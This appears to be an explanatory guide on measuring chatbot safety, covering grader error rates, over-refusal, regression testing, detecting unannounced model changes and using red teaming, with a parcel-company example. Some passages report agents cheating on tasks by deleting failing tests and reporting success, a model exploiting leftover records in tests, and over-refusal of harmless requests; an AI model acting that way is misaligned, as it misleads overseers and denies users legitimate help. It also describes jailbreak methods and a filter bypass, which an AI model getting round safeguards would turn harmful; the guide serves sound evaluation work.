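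which is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either rate is low. At its best threshold Perspective reached 0.33. That could mean that it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and that two flags in three were wrong, or that it caught them all and four flags in five were wrong. Incivility and toxicity are different concepts, though, so the result counts more against borrowing the tool than against the tool itself. Researchers have borrowed it a great deal, often without mentioning the mismatch.

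Another problem arises when developers use the same classifier to clean a model's training data and to grade the finished model. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents labelled non-toxic, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Perspective both labelled the documents and scored the outputs, so the experiment can't show whether the model became less toxic or only learned to avoid what Perspective flags. Banning a list of swearwords lowered the probability only to 0.43, which suggests that the scores do depend on more than swearing.

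Hartmann and colleagues concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own tools. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without notice and will close the service at the end of 2026, so developers need a replacement in any case. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so uses the same concept of toxicity.

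### Pass rates for each policy

Most developers now report separate pass rates for separate harms. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) moved in this direction by using five benchmarks instead of a single toxicity score, and OpenAI publishes its results by category. The parcel company might have one rule against insults, one against threats and one against revealing personal data. For each rule, it writes prompts, gives a grader the rule and the replies, and reports the share of replies that pass.

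The main advantage of reporting each area separately is that a good result in one can't hide a bad result in another. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average pass rates of 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A single average would have hidden this gap, though some of it may come from harder prompts or a stricter grader for privacy and impersonation.

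The grader is usually a language model, either a general-purpose one with a written rubric or a **guard model**, such as Meta's Llama Guard, trained specifically to classify harmful text. Both accept a policy as part of their input, so a company can in principle change its definition of harm by editing that policy, which it could not do with Perspective.

Changing the policy given to a grader may have little effect on its verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that language models acting as safety graders mostly applied their default standard of harm even when instructed to apply a different policy. A company can easily test for this by reversing one rule, having the grader mark the same replies again, and checking whether the verdicts change. If they don't, the company's "policy pass rate" is a poor measure of compliance with its policy.

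### How often model graders err

Developers who check their graders against people often report high agreement. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 replies, half of which the model had marked unsafe, and found 93% agreement. People marked 112 of the replies unsafe, which implies that the model missed about 13 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged one safe reply, so its harm rates were somewhat too low.

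Error rates need careful reading because authors calculate them in different ways. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its grader, but both figures are shares of all 270 replies checked. The remaining figures imply that the grader missed about 13% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

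Graders do best when they can compare a reply with a reference answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had a summary of the expected unsafe answer to each question and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. It agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 examples, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (97%). Without a reference answer, graders' reliability depends heavily on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found model graders fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different graders also often disagreed about the same reply.

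A grader can agree with human annotators on most decisions and still be poor at detecting rare harms. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade their 1,250 replies in four harm categories, for 5,000 decisions in total. Human annotators had marked 146 of these as harmful. GPT-5 agreed with them on 93.4% of decisions, but a grader that called everything safe would have agreed on 97.1%. GPT-5 flagged about 303 cases, of which 233 were false alarms, and missed 76 of the 146 harmful ones, giving a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.48. When it graded the prompts, where harm was far more common, its precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.92.

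Of the errors, 47% occurred because the reply explained a harmful subject for educational purposes, and 44% because the grader gave too much weight to alarming words. Critics of Perspective had complained of much the same problem, which persists with a far more capable model.

A little arithmetic shows what such errors do to a metric. If r is the true rate of harmful replies, s is the share of them that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

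measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

A grader that catches 90% of harmful replies (s = 90%) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (f = 2%) would agree with people 94% of the time on a sample that is half harmful and half harmless. If it grades 50,000 chatbot replies of which 100 (0.2%) are harmful, it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 998 others. The measured rate is then 2.18%, about eleven times the true rate. If the next version of the chatbot halves the number of harmful replies to 50, the measured rate falls only to 2.09%, so the company can hardly see the improvement.

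People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged replies, which in this example means about 1,100 texts instead of 50,000. To estimate the misses, they also have to read a random sample of the replies that the grader passed. When harm is this rare, the sample has to be large, and the estimate will still be rough.

Text from adversarial tests is harder to grade than ordinary traffic. Models now do so well on WildGuardTest, an older test of content moderation, that Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, dropped it from one of its indexes in November. But attacks can produce much stranger text than such tests contain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and used an automated grader to pick out the replies it counted as successful attacks. People read 6,642 of these replies and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful.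 Four other automated graders then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they were right little more than half the time.

"Coin flip" fairly describes that result but not graders in general. The sample contained only replies that one grader had already flagged, so it left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The other four graders were all specialised classifiers from 2024, and current models may do better. The finding matters most for attack success rates, which count the kind of reply in the sample.

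Grader errors matter more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled versions of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any reply. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will probably report at least one false success among 100 of them. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the grader's precision and the lowest afterwards.

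Adding more graders has limited benefit because their errors appear to have common causes, so a majority vote can't be relied on to remove them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders were nearly unanimous and still wrong on some requests. When all the others had misjudged a reply, the remaining one could be right as rarely as 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons' documentation for the industry safety benchmark AILuminate, lists errors by the grading model as a source of uncertainty, along with the choice of prompts and the variation between replies. If a developer publishes a pass rate of 99.2% without its grader's error rates, readers can't tell whether the decimal place is meaningful.

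### Why a harm metric needs an over-refusal metric

A low harm rate may only mean that the chatbot refuses too much, so the company also has to test it on harmless requests, which should resemble the harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. A model that reacts only to words such as "kill" will do badly on either the harmless prompts or the unsafe ones. However, the lab now lists the test as saturated, so small differences between current models' scores are not very informative.

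In December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it complies with harmless ones about the same type of harm (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals. The index draws on four public evaluations and one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

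Reports should still give the component scores alongside a combined score, because models that behave differently can get the same total. If refusing harmful requests carries two thirds of the weight and answering harmless ones carries the rest, a model that refuses everything scores 67 out of 100. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90, as does one that refuses every harmful request but answers only 70% of harmless ones. Of the two models that score 90, a parcel company would probably want the first and a chemistry supplier might want the second.

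The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now because the right response to them depends on judgement or context. This makes the grading more reliable but excludes much of what could go wrong at a parcel company. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, since an attacker could remove those. The ranking therefore reflects what a determined attacker would face, and it may understate the safety of a product that adds a good filter to an open-weight model.

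Refusals also have to be graded, and simple graders can misclassify them. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, the published results for that over-refusal test come from software that looks for typical refusal phrases. Such a grader would count a reply as helpful if it avoided those phrases, even if it contained six warnings and only one useful sentence. On the harmful requests, it could count a reply containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal even if the reply went on to give instructions.

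### When the harm is an action

All these methods assess text, but an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks) can do harm even when its text is inoffensive. Suppose a fraudster persuades the parcel chatbot to redirect somebody else's delivery. The reply "All done! Your parcel will arrive at the new address tomorrow" would get a toxicity score near zero and pass every rule against insults and threats, even though the tool call that changed the address was harmful.

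To catch harmful actions by an AI agent, a grader has to check what the agent did and what changed as a result, over the whole run rather than in a single reply. Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls among the things its index doesn't yet cover. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, already has a separate measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent might, for instance, delete a failing software test instead of fixing the fault and then politely report success, which a toxicity score would not detect. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

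Grading actions is sometimes easier than grading words. After each test run, the parcel company can compare its address database with the expected state and count the unauthorised changes, without using a language model as a grader. It should also count the legitimate address changes that the chatbot failed to make, because a chatbot that never changed the database would otherwise get a perfect score.

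## How do regression tests catch changes after an update?

Two versions of the parcel chatbot can have the same pass rate even though new failures have replaced old ones. Regression testing therefore compares the two versions' results on each test case.

### Why ordinary regression tests don't fit

A language model's replies vary, so a test may fail even when nothing has changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to the "flaky" tests familiar to programmers, which pass or fail at random.

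The same prompt can get different replies even when the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, is zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that servers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the calculation, and that successive requests may run on different hardware.

Testers also cannot simply compare the new text with the old. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) had models write the same program repeatedly at temperature zero. In Python, Mistral Medium produced 50 different programs in 50 runs, and all 50 passed the tests that the model had written for them. In Rust, where Jacopin supplied the tests, it again wrote 50 different programs, but 19 failed to compile. A text comparison would have flagged the working programs along with the broken ones.

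Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) conclude in *CASPER* that a single failed case doesn't prove a fault and that an overall average is too coarse to show which behaviour has changed. They divide the test suite into groups of related cases, called slices. The regression test fails if performance on any slice falls below a threshold, such as the previous version's result.

### Running the comparison

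The company first freezes its test cases. Each case needs the customer's message, the conversation so far, a copy of the help pages, a database of invented customers and a fixed date, because the right answer to "my parcel is two days late" depends on the day. Every run should start from a clean copy of all this. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left over from earlier trials.

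The suite can start small. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, while Zhou recommends a compact set that covers the main workflows and past failures.

The baseline should include the old version's replies as well as its grades, with the date and full configuration. If the old version is still available, the company should rerun it alongside the new one, because a hosted model may have changed since the stored run. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the company can at least regrade the stored replies with the current grader.

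The parcel company also needs a list of changes that trigger a run. Zhou lists changes to the model, prompt, retrieval rules and documents. Muse and colleagues add changes to ordinary supporting code, external tools, input and output filters, and settings such as temperature. A nightly run is also sensible, since nobody at the company will know to start one after an unannounced change.

Testers then run both versions under the same settings, apart from the change under test. If an update replaces both the model and the prompt, an extra run with only one of them changed helps to show which caused any difference in the replies. The same grader marks all the replies, preferably without being told which version produced them.

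To run each of 300 cases ten times on both versions, the company has to generate and grade 6,000 replies for every change. Muse and colleagues reduce this work for coding agents by first running a few representative cases from each slice on the new version. They compare the agent's logs with those from the old version, including how it moved between reading, editing and testing code, and then start with the slices that seem most likely to have regressed. This order found regressed slices earlier than a random one did. A parcel chatbot would need different signals, because theirs describe how an agent fixes software.

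### Newly broken and newly fixed cases

A case is **newly broken** if the old version passed it and the new one fails, and **newly fixed** if the reverse happened. Suppose the company runs its 300 cases once on versions 7 and 8:

| Kind of case | Cases | Version 7 passes | Version 8 passes | Newly broken | Newly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | 120 | 117 | 120 | 0 | 3 |
| Insults and threats | 100 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
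| Other customers' data | 80 | 80 | 77 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 296 | 296 | 3 | 3 |

Both versions pass 98.7% of cases, but version 8 gets three more delivery dates right and reveals private data in three cases where version 7 did not. If B cases are newly broken and F newly fixed among N cases, then

change in pass rate = (F − B) / N

share of cases that changed = (F + B) / N.

Here the pass rate hasn't changed, although the results of 2% of the cases have. A gate that allowed at most two newly broken cases would stop version 8.

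The team has to rule out chance before attributing new failures to the update. If each of the 300 cases passed 99% of the time under both versions, running each version once would produce, on average, about three newly broken cases (300 × 0.99 × 0.01) and three newly fixed ones. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies compressed models, measures this noise by rerunning the original model with different batch sizes and counting the answers that change. The parcel company can measure its own noise by running version 7 more than once and comparing the results.

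The three newly broken cases in the table all involve private data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The team should repeat them, say 20 times on each version. If version 8 reveals an address in 15 of the 20 runs and version 7 never does, the update is almost certainly responsible. If both versions do it occasionally, the problem is an old one that the single baseline run missed, and it still needs fixing even though it isn't a regression. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes a test for chance in its definition, counting only a statistically significant decline in quality as a regression.

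### What the checks look for

The simplest checks are exact rules in ordinary code, for example that a quoted delivery date matches the database. A rule of this kind would have caught a regression that Jacopin found in Anthropic's Haiku models. When the prompt contained test examples that the model had to keep, Claude 3 Haiku kept them all, Claude 3.5 Haiku deleted them all, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

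Exact rules can also reject good answers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive scaffold.

A constraint rules out certain content without fixing the wording of the reply. To test the constraint "must not reveal an account number", the company can put made-up identifiers in the test data and search every reply for them, as Zhou suggests. A search for the exact digits would miss a number spelled out in words, so the check should also cover common variants.

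When an agent takes a harmful action, the failure can be very hard to reproduce because it may depend on a particular chain of model replies and tool results. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that records the chain, then runs new code at chosen points and supplies everything else from the record. In tests on six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling the model. Replay is well suited to testing for bugs in the code around the model, but it can't detect a change in the model if the model's replies come from the record.

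**Metamorphic tests** check whether a system's answers to related inputs differ or match as they should, so nobody has to know the right answer to each input. A typing error or an extra space in a customer's message shouldn't change the delivery date the system gives or turn a refusal into an answer. Zhou similarly uses paired prompts to look for bias, changing only a person's age, gender or ethnicity. Other edits should change the answer, such as inserting "not" into a product review being classified as positive or negative.

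*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) turns this idea into a regression test. The tool stores pairs of original and altered texts and runs the old and new versions of a text classifier on them. It keeps only the pairs whose original text both versions classify correctly, then compares how often each version also handles the altered text correctly. If the new version's rate is lower by more than a set amount, the tool flags a regression, and serious regressions block the release.

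A regression-testing tool was tried on four versions of a classifier, covering three updates: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). Across 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved extra spaces, changed capitalization or typing errors.

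In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of texts that kept their correct label after the tool inserted spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%, and the old version was not much better. This weakens the comparison slightly, because a poor classifier can look misleadingly stable. One that gave every text the same label, for example, would never change its answer because of an extra space.

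The study shows that an update can improve accuracy while making a system more fragile, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens to chatbots. Its classifiers were older, much smaller language models from the BERT family, and they chose from a few labels instead of writing replies. Testing a chatbot this way would require several replies to each version of a message, and a grader to decide whether the replies mean the same thing.

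Some policies, such as "be polite", need a grader's judgement. If the grader is a hosted model, it can also change between runs. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) studied this kind of task, using toxicity detection to examine how prompts behaved across OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Grading replies from both versions of the chatbot in the same session reduces the risk of mistaking a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot.

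Comparing the length, sentiment or refusal rate of all replies before and after an update can also reveal changes that checks on individual replies miss. An updated model might become curt with everyone even though each reply passes a politeness check. The comparison would show that replies had become shorter, but not whether they were worse.

### Keeping hard tests separate

Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations distinguishes regression tests from capability tests. Regression tests cover tasks the system already handles, so nearly 100% should pass, and a drop suggests that something has broken. Capability tests measure progress on tasks the system still often fails, so their pass rate should start low. Once the system passes a capability test reliably, the test can "graduate" to the regression suite. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs separate suites for quality and for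 regressions.

Combining regression and capability tests into one score can hide a serious regression. Suppose a system passes 297 of 300 regression tests and 90 of 300 capability tests, for a combined score of 64.5%. After an update it passes 287 and 120, and the combined score rises to 67.8%. The team would see an improvement and might overlook at least ten newly broken cases.

Anthropic points out that tests on which a model already scores near 100% can still detect regressions but leave no room to show improvement. A product team that looked only at its regression suite might therefore see no reason to adopt a much better model.

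### Accepting, fixing or rolling back

After the comparison, the company has to accept the update, fix it or go back to the previous version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends that companies using somebody else's model write their own requirements for this decision, since the supplier can't know what each product depends on. The paper groups tests by risk and sets a separate standard that the update must meet for each group before release. Its example for an assistant that writes code requires a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting in every structured output and no security violations.

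They tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt by hand three to five times in Claude's web interface. Authentication and database functions stayed stable, but structured output varied more from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in unrequested data. A program expecting the original format could fail on either response, even if the code was correct.

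Given a prompt with missing data, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the requested output, while three newer models returned an empty result because of security concerns. A company could reasonably call that a regression or an improvement, depending on what it wants the system to do when information is missing, so the requirements have to come first.

The trial shows that the method can find such differences, but it used too few prompts and runs to show how common they are. Chishti and colleagues also say that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A rule that allows no failures can be especially troublesome. If a harmless formatting error occurs in one reply in 1,000, a test with 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one, even if the update changed nothing. The company may accept that many false alarms when testing for leaked addresses, but it probably shouldn't when testing for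 misplaced commas.

If an update fails the regression tests, the company can rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model. It can then rerun the whole suite, because a fix can break something else. The company can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old model.

Developers who train their own models can also try to prevent "negative flips", which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) used additional training to make a new model more compatible with its predecessor. In classification tests, this reduced negative flips by 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1% to 5% when the versions differed greatly in performance. Compatibility therefore seems hardest to preserve when the new model is much better than the old one, which is when customers most want to upgrade.

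### Fine-tuning and compression

An update can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. For example, a parcel company might fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, on old conversations so that it adopts the company's tone. Chauvin and colleagues cite evidence from Qi and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning in one domain affects a model's replies in others. Qi and colleagues' main finding is the title of their paper, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* The tests for harmful requests are therefore still needed after a model is trained on polite, harmless conversations.

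The evidence on compression is less direct. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing a model by quantization changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is surprising for multiple-choice questions, because a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer. But models tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so more of those change. Suppose a model gets 700 questions right and 300 wrong. If compression changes 3% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones, 21 right answers become wrong and 54 wrong answers change. If 21 of those 54 become right, accuracy stays the same.

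*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work showing that compression does the most damage where the original model already had low confidence. If the same is true of refusals, responses to borderline requests would change first, and a test suite of only blatantly harmful requests would miss those changes.

In Hossain and colleagues' trial, distillation caused the most flagged regressions and quantization caused only one. Those results concern typing errors and spaces, and the multiple-choice results concern accuracy. They show that compression can change a model's behaviour even when the average stays steady, but not how often it makes a model comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning or compressing a model, a team should rerun its attacks, ordinary harmful requests and harmless requests, and compare the results with the original model's.

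### Detecting changes nobody announced

A company can't always tell when its supplier has compressed or replaced a model. Chishti and colleagues suspected one such change when a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. With so few runs, chance is also a plausible explanation. If the model had a 90% chance of passing each run on both days, it would still have about a 24% chance of passing all five runs on the first day and failing at least one of five on the second.

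Chishti and colleagues cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They say this happened without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original researchers had explicitly compared different versions. The fall therefore isn't evidence of a silent change, though it still matters to anyone who upgraded.

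A more systematic approach is to sample text at intervals and check whether its distribution has shifted. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

For word counts, F₁(x) is the share of old texts with at most x words, and F₂(x) is the same share for new texts. D is the largest gap between F₁(x) and F₂(x) at any x. If 40% of the old texts but 55% of the new ones have at most 50 words, D is at least 0.15. A gap too large to be due to chance suggests that the model has changed.

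The team collected 22,000 invented reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI models. They then mixed texts from two of the models to see how small a difference they could detect. With 11,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts alone detected a difference of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time. With 22,000, it detected a two-point difference 84% of the time but never detected a one-point difference. A supplier that moved 1% of its traffic to a new model could therefore go undetected. The models are now obsolete, and the team compared models it already knew to be different rather than detecting a real change by a supplier.

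Another of their experiments shows that a test can detect a change without revealing its cause. They added a line to the instructions of Meta's Llama 3 telling it to ignore a statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. The average sentiment of its book reviews, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Calling it the "brightest and happiest" model instead also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but anyone who guessed the instruction from the direction of the shift would have got the second one wrong.

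Generating thousands of texts for each check is costly, so Chauvin and colleagues monitored token probabilities instead. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The team sent the letter "x" every hour, requested one token in return and looked for lasting shifts in these values. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost $0.14 a year for each endpoint (a particular model served by a particular provider), compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

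Over more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or about one for every 14 months of monitoring an endpoint. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. They set a high bar for flagging a change, but no provider confirmed one. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two didn't reply.

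Most services don't report these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get around this by looking for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can then make it favour one of them nearly every time. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days with up to five such prompts each and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

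Dishonest providers are harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise unusual test queries and send them to the original model while giving ordinary customers a cheaper one. The paper's test can detect a compressed substitute, but the auditor needs a faithful copy of the model the provider claims to serve, which limits the test to open-weight models.

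None of these detectors can show whether a change makes the chatbot more likely to insult a customer or reveal an address. But the methods that check only the first token use few enough resources to run every hour, and an alarm is a good reason to run the regression suite immediately instead of waiting for the nightly test.

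## How do the three practices work together?

A regression suite can hold only failures that somebody has already found, and red teaming can supply them. Zhou joins the two practices in a two-stage scheme. In the exploration stage, people or attack software look for ways to make the system break its rules on safety, privacy or scope. The team sorts the successful attacks and turns some into test cases that others can repeat. In the consolidation stage, the team adds those cases to its permanent suites.

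Most of the work falls between finding an attack and recording it, when the team has to confirm the failure, rate its severity, write variants and fix the fault. The team then stores the variants as regression cases, measures how often the failure occurs in realistic traffic, monitors the live system and searches again. Zhou drew on experience with an assistant in clinical research software for this framework but has not yet evaluated it across organisations. The framework sets no thresholds, so a company that adopts it has to choose its own.

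### From a discovery to a stored case

In a hypothetical example, a customer pastes an angry complaint into the parcel company's customer-service chatbot and asks it to reword the text politely. The complaint refers to the courier by an ethnic insult. The chatbot corrects the grammar and softens the tone but keeps the insult. A red teamer discovers this while trying unusual uses of the chatbot.

To confirm the failure, the red teamer sends the same request 20 times to the deployed configuration, with all filters on, and 11 of the replies contain the insult. The red teamer then looks for the part that let it through. Zhou treats the guardrails, the code that assembles the prompt, and the surrounding application as separate layers, and aims each test at the layer most responsible for the risk. In this case, the output filter skips any wording that the customer used first, because the chatbot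 sometimes has to quote complaints. The system prompt has no instruction about insults in text that customers supply.

The team rates the finding as serious but not critical. The customer already knows the insult, but the reworded complaint may go to the depot, where the courier could read it.

One prompt is a poor test, because an engineer could fix that exact wording and nothing else. The team therefore writes 40 variants with different insults, languages and tasks, such as asking for a more formal version, a shorter one or a translation. The engineers can read 30 of them. Someone outside the engineering team holds out the other 10, which fits Zhou's advice to separate developers from independent validators.

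The team holds out whole types of request, including all the translations. If it shuffled 40 close paraphrases and drew 10 at random, the engineers would have a near copy of almost every held-out case. The team also collects 500 harmless rewording requests, some of which mention a nationality for innocent reasons ("the Polish bakery next door took my parcel in").

The engineers then add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot not to reword complaints that insult an ethnic group. The team samples 20 replies to each variant before and after the change. It also runs the new version alongside the old one on 100,000 real conversations without showing customers the new replies, a method Zhou calls shadow deployment.

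### Applying a release gate

Before anyone ran these tests, the company had set a limit for each measurement:

| Measurement | Before the fix | After the fix | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies repeating an insult, 30 stored variants | 45% | 2% | At most 5% | Pass |
| Replies repeating an insult, 10 held-out variants | 45% | 15% | At most 5% | Fail |
| Average toxicity score on traffic | 0.031 | 0.031 | Rise of at most 0.002 | Pass |
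| Refusals of harmless rewording requests | 1% | 6% | Rise of at most 2 points | Fail |

The gate blocks the fix. If the company had checked only the stored variants, it would have seen failures fall from 270 of 600 replies to 12 and released the fix.

The held-out result suggests that the fix is too narrow, but ten variants are too few to show by how much. Suppose all 30 remaining failures came from two translation requests, each of which failed 15 times out of 20. The evidence would then be two bad variants in ten, and at 95% confidence the share of such variants that still fail badly could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The team has still learned that the new line covers rewording but apparently not translation.

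Average toxicity doesn't noticeably change because such requests are rare. If they make up 10 of the 100,000 conversations, the old version repeats an insult in about 4.5 of them, and the new one would do so in about 1.5 at the held-out failure rate. Removing three very toxic replies lowers the average score by roughly 0.00003, which is far too little to detect. The traffic metric would never have revealed this fault, but the team can use it to see how little the fault adds to overall toxicity, which they couldn't learn from the red team's finding.

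If 3,000 of the same conversations contain harmless rewording requests, refusals rise from about 30 to 180. The company would be turning away 150 more customers to prevent three insults. Some companies might accept that trade-off to prevent a serious enough harm, but here a better fix is probably available, because the new line seems to make the chatbot more likely to refuse any complaint that mentions a nationality.

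A gate with separate limits reveals these conflicts. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole cycle, with a gate that accepts a newly trained model only if it is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. If no candidate passes, the system keeps the current model and stops.

Zheng and colleagues also measure any loss of helpfulness against the original model rather than the previous round's, which prevents small losses from adding up. If the parcel company allowed refusals to rise by two percentage points with each update, five updates could all pass and still take refusals from 1% to 11%. If the limit were tied to the original version, refusals could never exceed 3%.

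Every release gate also needs a plan for what happens when a test fails. If the company blocks the fix, the old chatbot stays in service and still repeats the insult in 45% of the test replies. Zhou suggests that a failed test might trigger further review or an incident response, besides blocking a release. The parcel company could switch off rewording for messages that contain a listed insult while the engineers work on a better fix.

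Their next attempt might change the output filter to catch ethnic insults even in quoted text. Zhou would allow a lighter set of tests for a minor prompt edit than for a new model, but it is hard to judge in advance which edits are minor. A single prompt line that Anthropic used to limit the length of Claude Code's replies lowered the score on one test by 3%. If the whole suite takes an hour, running all of it is safer.

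After release, the company can watch the refusal rate directly, since 3,000 harmless rewording requests are enough to reveal a jump of a few percentage points. It can't monitor the insults that way, so someone has to search the logs for rewording and translation requests that contain listed insults and read the replies. Zhou also recommends rerunning selected tests on the live configuration and raising an alert when a case that used to pass begins to fail.

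### The tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through a much larger version of this cycle before it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests while starting a new wave of red teaming with the company's latest attack software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports three kinds of robustness test. The jailbreak tests all attack the model without the filters that protect it in deployment, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

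The simplest test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI then counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help. OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers it trained against.

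Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the prompts, depending on the category, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused between 5.8% and 59%. The published table combines the two halves, so it doesn't give the score on the held-out attacker alone, but it does limit what that score can be. If Astra refused 98.2% of a set overall, it must have refused at least 96.4% of each half, because it can't have refused more than 100% of the other. If GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% overall, it can't have refused more than 20.6% of either half.

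| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, all | GPT-5.6 Sol, most it can have refused in the held-out half | Astra, all | Astra, least it can have refused in the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 11.6% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 20.6% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 43.2% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 100% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

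For biology and moderate violence, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol even on the held-out attacker's prompts, no matter how the combined results split between the two halves. For cyberattacks, we can't tell from the combined figures whether it did better on those prompts. Astra probably improved on both halves there too, but OpenAI would have to publish the results for each half to prove it.

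### Why old attacks make a new model look good

The attackers were trying to beat earlier models, so their prompts favour any model that wasn't the target. Even a large gap between two models on these prompts therefore doesn't measure how much safer the new one is.

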